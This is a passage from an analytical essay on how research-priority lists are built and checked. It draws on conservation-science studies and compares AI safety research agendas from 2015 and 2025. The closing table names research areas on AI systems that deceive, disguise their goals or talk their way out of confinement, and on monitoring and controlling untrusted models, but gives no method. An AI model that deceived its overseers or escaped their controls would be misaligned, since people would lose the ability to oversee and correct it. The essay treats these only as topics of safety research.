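The effect is strongest on short lists. If rater A had scored 70 items instead of three, with the same mean and standard deviation, adding W would have raised s only from 10 to about 13.6, and X would still have led by about 0.24. Wintle and colleagues started with 70 issues, so one more would rarely have mattered. But they cut the list to 34 before the participants scored it again. If the cut removed the issues that a participant disliked most, her remaining scores would probably be closer together, and the same small preference would have a larger effect. Differences between the two rounds therefore can't be attributed only to people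 changing their minds.

### Two definitions of serious harm

Definitions can change a ranking as much as the list of options can. The threshold for severe harm in the 2025 survey was 100 deaths or $10 billion in financial damage, while the threshold for catastrophe in the 2026 Delphi study was a million deaths or $100 billion. The second definition requires 10,000 times as many deaths but only ten times as much damage.

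If the two halves of each definition are equally serious, dividing the money by the deaths gives the price at which each treats a death as equivalent to a financial loss:

- In the 2025 survey, $10 billion / 100 deaths = $100 million per death.
- In the 2026 study, $100 billion / 1 million deaths = $100,000 per death.

Neither team proposed these figures as the value of a life, and raters can ignore them. American regulators typically value each death that a safety rule would prevent at a little over $10 million. The 2025 definition therefore gives each death almost ten times as much weight as regulators do, and the 2026 definition gives it about a hundredth as much.

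Some invented events show the effect:

| Event | Severe harm in 2025? | Catastrophe in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty medical system kills 200 people | Yes | No |
| A cyberattack costs $20 billion and kills nobody | Yes | No |
| A disaster kills 500,000 people and costs $50 billion | Yes | No |
| A market crash costs $150 billion and kills nobody | Yes | Yes |

A panellist who applied the 2026 thresholds literally would put the market crash in a higher category than the disaster that killed half a million people. The thresholds therefore favour risks that affect whole economies, where losses easily reach large sums. This may partly explain why inequality and unemployment was among the five risks that IDM reports as staying above a 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. The 2025 definition, by contrast, sets its threshold so low that it does not separate small disasters from enormous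 ones.

Funders should therefore check which harms the raters had in mind before treating agreement between the two studies as confirmation or disagreement as contradiction. Organisers could avoid much of the confusion by asking about deaths and money separately, but that would double the number of questions, and busy specialists already skip long questionnaires.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to randomise the list, which would let the organisers measure the effect of their choices. Half the raters could see tests of dangerous abilities as one area, and the other half could see them as six. The organisers could also shuffle the order of the areas for each person to check whether areas listed early get higher ratings.

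It is difficult to find enough people for such experiments. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, organisers need about 63 raters for each version, or 126 for a single area, to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between versions. O'Brien and colleagues had about five raters per area. AI Impacts can run such experiments because thousands of people reply, but most of its respondents are not specialists in safety. Organisers in a small field could test only the one or two decisions that matter most, such as whether to split the field's favourite topic.

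Making the items similar in breadth takes less work. Wintle and colleagues needed only one example to show participants how broad their issues should be. A funder might find it more useful for each item to represent roughly what $10 million could pay for. This would stop one topic from taking six places because somebody had described it in more detail. But organisers would have to estimate the cost of solving problems that are still open, and work that only makes sense as one large programme would be hard to include.

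Open answers can show what a list leaves out. If organisers ask people for their most important questions before showing them any options, the list cannot influence what they write. Open and closed questions may produce very different results. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 46% of respondents thought that a powerful AI system with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. Portfolio contrasts this survey with a study in which only 3% of over 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. These results do not conflict, because a person can be very worried about something that is not her main worry, and the samples also differed, but a reader who saw only one of them would be misled.

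Open answers have their own bias towards whatever people have read about recently. Researchers also have to sort the answers, so they still choose how broad each category is, such as whether to group "deepfakes" with "propaganda", but they do so after the survey instead of before it. They should at least publish the sorting so that others can redo it.

To address the problem with z-scores, organisers could ask everyone to rate the same ten or so reference items, and calculate each person's mean and standard deviation from those alone. Adding or removing other items would then not change the gap between X and Y. This would also help correct for groups of generous raters who score only their own field. However, people would have to rate some items they know little about, and a poor choice of reference items would distort all the other scores.

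Organisers can report results separately for each wording and each kind of respondent. AI Impacts keeps all its framings from one survey to the next and highlights in its reports how the results differ between them. It also found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who took it in North America, a difference that a combined average would hide. In a small survey, however, this may leave only two or three people in each group. Chance differences would look like real ones, and colleagues might be able to work out who gave which answer. If the organisers have promised anonymity, they may have to merge groups or publish only the largest comparisons.

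## Studies that went back to the lists later

Experiments on wording and options test one feature of a list at a time. A funder with a finished list also needs to know whether another group would have made roughly the same list, and what happened to the questions afterwards.

The best evidence from comparing lists and following them up comes from conservation science. The group procedure for choosing research questions began there in 2005, so within about ten years conservation scientists had lists from several countries, made in similar ways, and some were old enough to follow up. Lists on AI and engineered biology are mostly younger, and their designs vary so much that a comparison couldn't separate the effect of the people who took part from the effect of the method.

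### Eight lists from different groups

Kark, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Priority Questions and Horizon Scanning for Conservation*, compared eight lists of priority questions. Two were British, two were American, one each came from Canada, Switzerland and Israel, and one covered the whole world. Three of the authors sorted every question into ten categories by its wording alone, and a question could belong to several categories or none. They then calculated how closely the shares of the categories matched between each pair of lists.

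Most of the correlations were high. The Israeli list, for example, correlated at 0.94 with the global list and 0.95 with the Swiss one. The American lists matched the others least well.

However, only eight of the ten categories are subjects, such as climate change or marine life. The other two record how a question is put. "Descriptive" questions are about a problem, such as how grazing affects wildlife, and "proactive" ones are about a response, such as which tools keep invasive species out. In six of the eight lists these are the two largest categories, so they have a great influence on the correlations. Recalculating some of the figures from the published shares, without those two categories, gives a different picture:

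| Correlation of the Israeli list with | All ten categories | Eight subjects only |
|---|---|---|
| Global list (2009) | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Second British list (2010) | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Canadian list (2011) | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| First American list (2011) | 0.45 | 0.78 |

The American list goes from the worst match to a tie for the best. The groups therefore agreed less about subjects than the original figures suggest, and the Americans differed from the Israelis mainly in how they phrased their questions. With only eight subjects, two unrelated lists would have a correlation of at least 0.47 about one time in eight. The subjects are also so broad that a tenth of the questions on each of two lists could be about marine life without the lists sharing any.

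How a group words its questions still matters to a funder, because it affects whether the money pays for studies of problems or tests of solutions. The share of proactive questions ranged from 22.5% in both American lists to 75.6% in the Israeli one. Kark and colleagues suggest that the Israeli share was high partly because the group included several committed practitioners from conservation organisations. Drafting habits may also have contributed, since many Israeli questions have two halves, such as how different energy sources affect wildlife and how to minimise the harm. Of the list's 45 questions, 17 count as descriptive and 34 as proactive, so at least six must count as both.

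The share of questions on some subjects varied almost as much. Climate change appeared in 4.4% of the Israeli questions and 30% of those in the second American list. Politics and policy ranged from 6% of the first British list to 40% of the Canadian questions.

Kark and colleagues argue that the similarities help to validate the procedure, and that different regional needs can explain the variation. But if agreement supports the method and disagreement only reflects local conditions, no result could count against it. The researchers' predictions are a better test. Because over half of Israel is arid or semi-arid, they expected fresh water to get more attention there than in Britain, Canada, Switzerland or the United States. It appeared in 8.9% of the Israeli questions, compared with 26.1% in the second British list and 20% in the Canadian one. They also expected Israel to give more attention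 to problems that cross borders. Israel did have the highest share, but only one more such question than the first American list.

### Shared organisers and shared omissions

The eight groups were not independent. William Sutherland led the two British exercises and the global one, then advised the Israeli project and co-wrote the comparison. The Israeli organisers also borrowed 56 questions from the earlier lists, nearly a fifth of their 301 candidates. (The paper gives the number as 60 at one point, but only 56 fits the total.) These questions were on subjects that the public had missed or only partly covered, so they made the candidates more like those of other countries on the subjects in which local people had shown the least interest. The workshop participants rewrote most of the questions, so the effect on the final list was probably smaller.

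Kark and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend using the comparison to learn about the process, not to draw detailed conclusions about differences between countries.

Even independent groups could agree because they avoid the same subject. Israel's population has grown about tenfold in 60 years, which puts great pressure on its wildlife, yet only one of the 45 questions dealt directly with population. None of the eight lists gave the subject more than 7.5% of its places. The paper suggests that many scientists and officials avoid it because it touches on religion and culture. If this is right, another group would probably leave it out too, and their agreement would show only a shared reluctance to discuss it. The same could easily happen with catastrophic risks, for example if a question might embarrass the governments or companies that employ the participants.

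To test properly whether a list is repeatable, researchers would have to give two similar groups the same instructions and keep them apart until both had finished. The eight exercises differed in their timing, aims and mix of scientists and officials, so comparing their lists cannot separate the effect of chance from the effect of these differences.

### One group with two sets of instructions

The Israeli project allows a different, cleaner comparison, because the same people chose priority questions and carried out a horizon scan at the same workshop. For the priority list, they looked for questions whose answers would do most for conservation in Israel, and for the scan, they looked for issues that would matter in 10 to 25 years but were getting too little attention.

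| Subject | Share of 45 priority questions | Share of 8 horizon-scan topics |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 4.4% | 25% |
| Marine life | 11% | 37.5% |
| Benefits people get from ecosystems | 11% | 0% |

The horizon scan suggests that Israeli conservationists considered climate change a problem for later, although the priority list alone might give the impression that they cared little about it. The numbers are small, since 25% of the scan is only two topics, and the group ran out of time and voted on the scan by email the following week. But climate change also took a larger share of the horizon scans than of the priority lists in the British and global exercises.

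Across all ten categories, the two Israeli lists had a correlation of 0.71. The British priority lists had correlations of 0.51 and 0.69 with a British scan, and the global list had correlations of 0.46 and 0.28 with two global scans. In the British and global comparisons, different people made the lists at different times, so the instructions alone don't explain the lower correlations.

### One hundred questions ten years later

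A list can also be judged by what researchers do with it. In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues (2018) returned to the global list, which a workshop had chosen in 2008. They measured how relevant each question still seemed and how much research it had received.

To measure relevance, they surveyed 222 conservation scientists and practitioners. Each person received ten randomly chosen questions and rated from 1 to 10 how much answering each one would help biodiversity worldwide. Each question received about 22 ratings, more than four times as many as a typical area received in the 2025 AI survey. Random assignment also prevented people from choosing to rate only questions in their own field.

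To measure research effort, the team searched a database for review papers published since 2009. They reasoned that a subject needs a fair amount of research before a review of it is useful. In a preliminary check, the number of reviews correlated at 0.97 with the number of ordinary papers. The searches returned 23,611 reviews. The team judged 6,934 of them by title and abstract, taking a random sample of 100 where a search returned more than 100, and found 2,142 that dealt with the question. From this they estimated an average of 53 reviews per question.

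The correlation between relevance and effort was 0.29. Researchers had written somewhat more about the questions that respondents considered relevant, but relevance accounted for only about 8% of the variation in effort.

Jucker and colleagues then identified 21 "knowledge gaps", meaning questions in the upper half for relevance and the lower half for effort. That number is less informative than it sounds. If relevance and effort were completely unrelated, about 25 of the 100 questions would meet the definition by chance. With a correlation of r and scores that follow a bell curve, the expected number is

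100 × (1/4 − arcsin(r)/2π)

which is about 20 when r is 0.29. A count of 21 is therefore almost exactly what the weak correlation implies.

The gaps were mainly about freshwater ecosystems, the way education and economic growth affect people's relationship with nature, and the effects of conservation projects. Three of the five questions with the fewest reviews were about the effects of conservation projects. A separate search gave some support for the freshwater gap, finding 72% more papers from the previous five years on marine conservation than on freshwater conservation.

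These gaps are not necessarily the best places for extra money. The study combines rough measures of importance and neglectedness but leaves out tractability. A question may have few reviews because nobody knows how to study it, or because one good experiment answered it. The number of reviews also doesn't show how much of a question has been answered. Climate change accounted for four of the ten most relevant questions and four of the ten most studied, so respondents did not consider the subject finished even after years of heavy research. Kark and colleagues hope that future exercises will estimate the scale, feasibility, resources and time involved in answering each question, which would provide much of the missing information.

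### The familiarity effect

Respondents also rated their familiarity with each question from 1 to 10. On average, they gave higher relevance scores to the questions they knew best, a pattern called the *familiarity effect*. Experience alone did not explain this, because people with long careers were familiar with more of the questions but tended to rate them as less relevant than newcomers did.

Questions about technological change, including nanotechnology, genetically modified organisms and renewable energy, scored by far the lowest for familiarity and significantly lower than the other themes for relevance. Jucker and colleagues doubt that conservationists considered technology unimportant, because drones and *gene drives* (which spread an altered gene through a wild population) were attracting a lot of interest at the time. They think respondents probably knew too little about these subjects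 to see why they mattered.

That is plausible, but the survey cannot prove it. People may give low scores to what they don't know, or they may not bother to learn about things that are irrelevant to their work, and either would produce the same correlation.

To get the final scores, the team gave more weight to respondents who were familiar with a question. This sounds like a remedy, but it does little for a question that hardly anyone knows. Suppose two questions are equally relevant, and every two points of familiarity a rater lacks lowers her score by one point:

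| | Familiarity of the two raters | Their scores | Simple average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known question | 8 and 6 | 8 and 7 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Little-known question | 4 and 2 | 6 and 5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Weighting gives more influence to the better-informed rater of each question. But both raters of the first question know more than either rater of the second, so the gap between the questions hardly changes. In the real survey, weighted and unweighted scores were also almost identical.

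An experiment could show whether ignorance causes the low scores. Organisers could give a random half of the raters a one-page briefing on each unfamiliar technology, then compare the two groups' scores. If the briefed raters gave higher scores, a low score from uninformed raters would be weak evidence that a question is unimportant. The briefing would have to include reasons for both doubt and concern, because a one-sided briefing could raise scores by persuading raters rather than informing them.

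The direction of the bias depends on who does the rating. When a broad group rates every question, one about a new technology may score low because few people understand it. When people choose what to rate, as they did for O'Brien and colleagues, the familiarity effect could raise every field's scores, and it could be hard to detect without uninformed raters for comparison. A funder interested in unfamiliar dangers should be especially careful with surveys in which everyone rates everything, since few people are likely to be working on a danger that few have heard of.

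### Signs of influence

By July 2016, 229 papers had cited the global list. Jucker and colleagues sorted them by the reason for the citation:

| Reason | Papers |
|---|---|
| To support a general statement that biodiversity matters | 104 |
| To justify research on a question or theme from the list | 70 |
| To help compile another list of questions | 32 |
| To point out a missing topic | 5 |
| Other | 18 |

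The 70 papers in the second row are the most promising evidence, but they are less than a third of the total. A researcher can also choose a topic first and look for a respectable citation when writing the introduction. Open Philanthropy had the same worry about grant applicants who relabel their usual work.

Wintle and colleagues report that horizon scans in Antarctic science led to roadmaps of the technology, transport, buildings and international cooperation that the research would need. National programmes then used this work to guide their investments. In Britain, the Natural Environment Research Council drew on the yearly conservation scans for its strategic planning. These cases are stronger evidence of influence than citations because they show that the lists reached people who control budgets.

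Even so, the programmes might have made similar investments without the scan. Scientists had presumably been asking for better access and equipment for years, and some of the people who make such lists may advise governments anyway. Wintle and colleagues describe a similar case. A 2013 conservation scan included the use of gene editing against invasive species and disease-carrying insects, and the idea then gained ground rapidly. They do not claim that the scan was responsible.

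Nor does influence show that a list chose well. A list that persuaded every government to study the wrong question would have enormous influence.

It is easier to study whether a list caused the research. Jucker's team studied only the 100 questions chosen in the global exercise, but the 158 that reached the final stage and missed the list would be a natural comparison group. If research on the two sets grew at similar rates before 2009, and research on the 100 grew much faster afterwards, the list probably made a difference. Questions close to the cut-off would be the most informative, because those who chose the list considered them nearly equal.

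A researcher could do the same for biosecurity in a few years. Kemp and colleagues also published the rejected candidates for their British list, so the researcher could check whether the chosen questions attracted more papers and grants than the near misses. Covid-19 would complicate the results, since it drew money to disease research regardless of which questions were on the list. For AI, Open Philanthropy's 2017 update followed up on the projects that won grants, but not the questions in the survey.

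### The AI lists of 2015 and 2025

Comparing an old AI list with a newer one can at least show which subjects lasted. The table pairs the 15 areas that O'Brien and colleagues call most promising with the closest material in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. The numbers in brackets are the 2025 ranks. The matches are judgement calls, and another reader might pair a few areas differently.

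| Areas in 2025 | Closest material in 2015 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception and persuasion (3); detecting hidden abilities (6) | AI systems that disguise their goals or talk their way out of confinement | Close |
| Monitoring AI agents (4); controlling untrusted models (15) | Containers, activity logs and automatic alarms | Close |
| Managing conflicts between values (10) | Ways to combine conflicting goals and ethical systems | Close |
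| Checking methods of interpreting models (13) | Reading a system's beliefs and goals from outside | Close |
| Predicting new abilities (1) | Forecasts of hardware, algorithms and warning signs | Partial |
| Tests of hacking ability (5); estimating cyber threats (9) | The likely use of AI in cyberattacks | Partial |
| Three areas on groups of AI agents (7, 8, 11) | Trust between networked systems; problems of coordination | Partial |
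| How language models reason (12) | General questions about transparency | Partial |
| Evaluation methods (14) | Secure test-beds and measures of general intelligence | Partial |
| Tests of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (2) | None | None |

Six of the 15 areas have a close match in the 2015 list and eight have a partial one. For example, one question from 2015 was whether people could keep an AI system in a virtual world without the system finding out. The 2025 area on deception includes a related topic, *situational awareness*, which covers a model's grasp of its own circumstances. Both lists also include the idea that a system could handle conflicting values by optimising for several objectives at once.

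The problems changed as AI developed. The 2015 survey covered how to run a hypothetical dangerous system, sealed in a container, on many machines without accidentally connecting it to the internet. By 2025, companies were deliberately giving AI agents access to outside systems, so the corresponding research is about monitoring what those agents do. A few scattered questions about groups of agents had grown into a whole category. The topic of reading a machine's intentions had also grown into a category, with seven areas on interpreting and explaining models, probably because of new methods as well as greater concern.

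The clearest addition is testing whether AI could help somebody make weapons of mass destruction. The 2015 survey covers autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, but has no question about a chatbot that gives expert advice on pathogens to a novice. Another addition is the theft of trained models, which the 2015 survey does not discuss. The 2025 candidates include several ways to stop thieves from copying a model, though none of the top 15 areas is mainly about theft.

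Many of the 2015 questions that seem to have vanished were not eligible for the 2025 survey. Its scope was technical, which excluded questions about unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, bans on autonomous weapons and the history of technological forecasts, so their absence does not show whether specialists had lost interest. Privacy and brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) were on the 2025 candidate list, but too few people rated them for a score.

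The 2015 authors singled out corrigibility as tractable. It is technical, so it was within the scope of the 2025 survey, yet none of the 105 areas has that name or is mainly about it. Some of the work may fit under control or training methods. The organisers never offered it to respondents as a separate area, so its absence was not the respondents' choice.

Specialists did rate a few of the older, more mathematical subjects in the 2025 survey. Designing AI systems that can be proved safe came 45th, and decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, came 53rd. Nobody rated these subjects in 2015, so the rankings don't show whether specialists had turned against them. The 2025 survey's two-year limit also put theoretical work at a disadvantage. To measure a change of opinion, organisers would have to ask similar people the same questions at both times.

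When a subject stays on the lists, the reason is equally hard to interpret. It may reflect good foresight in 2015, or the field's failure to solve the problem in ten years. Both are probably partly true for reading a machine's intentions. In 2025, raters considered it important to get a model to reveal what it knows, but they were much less confident that another $10 million would bring progress.
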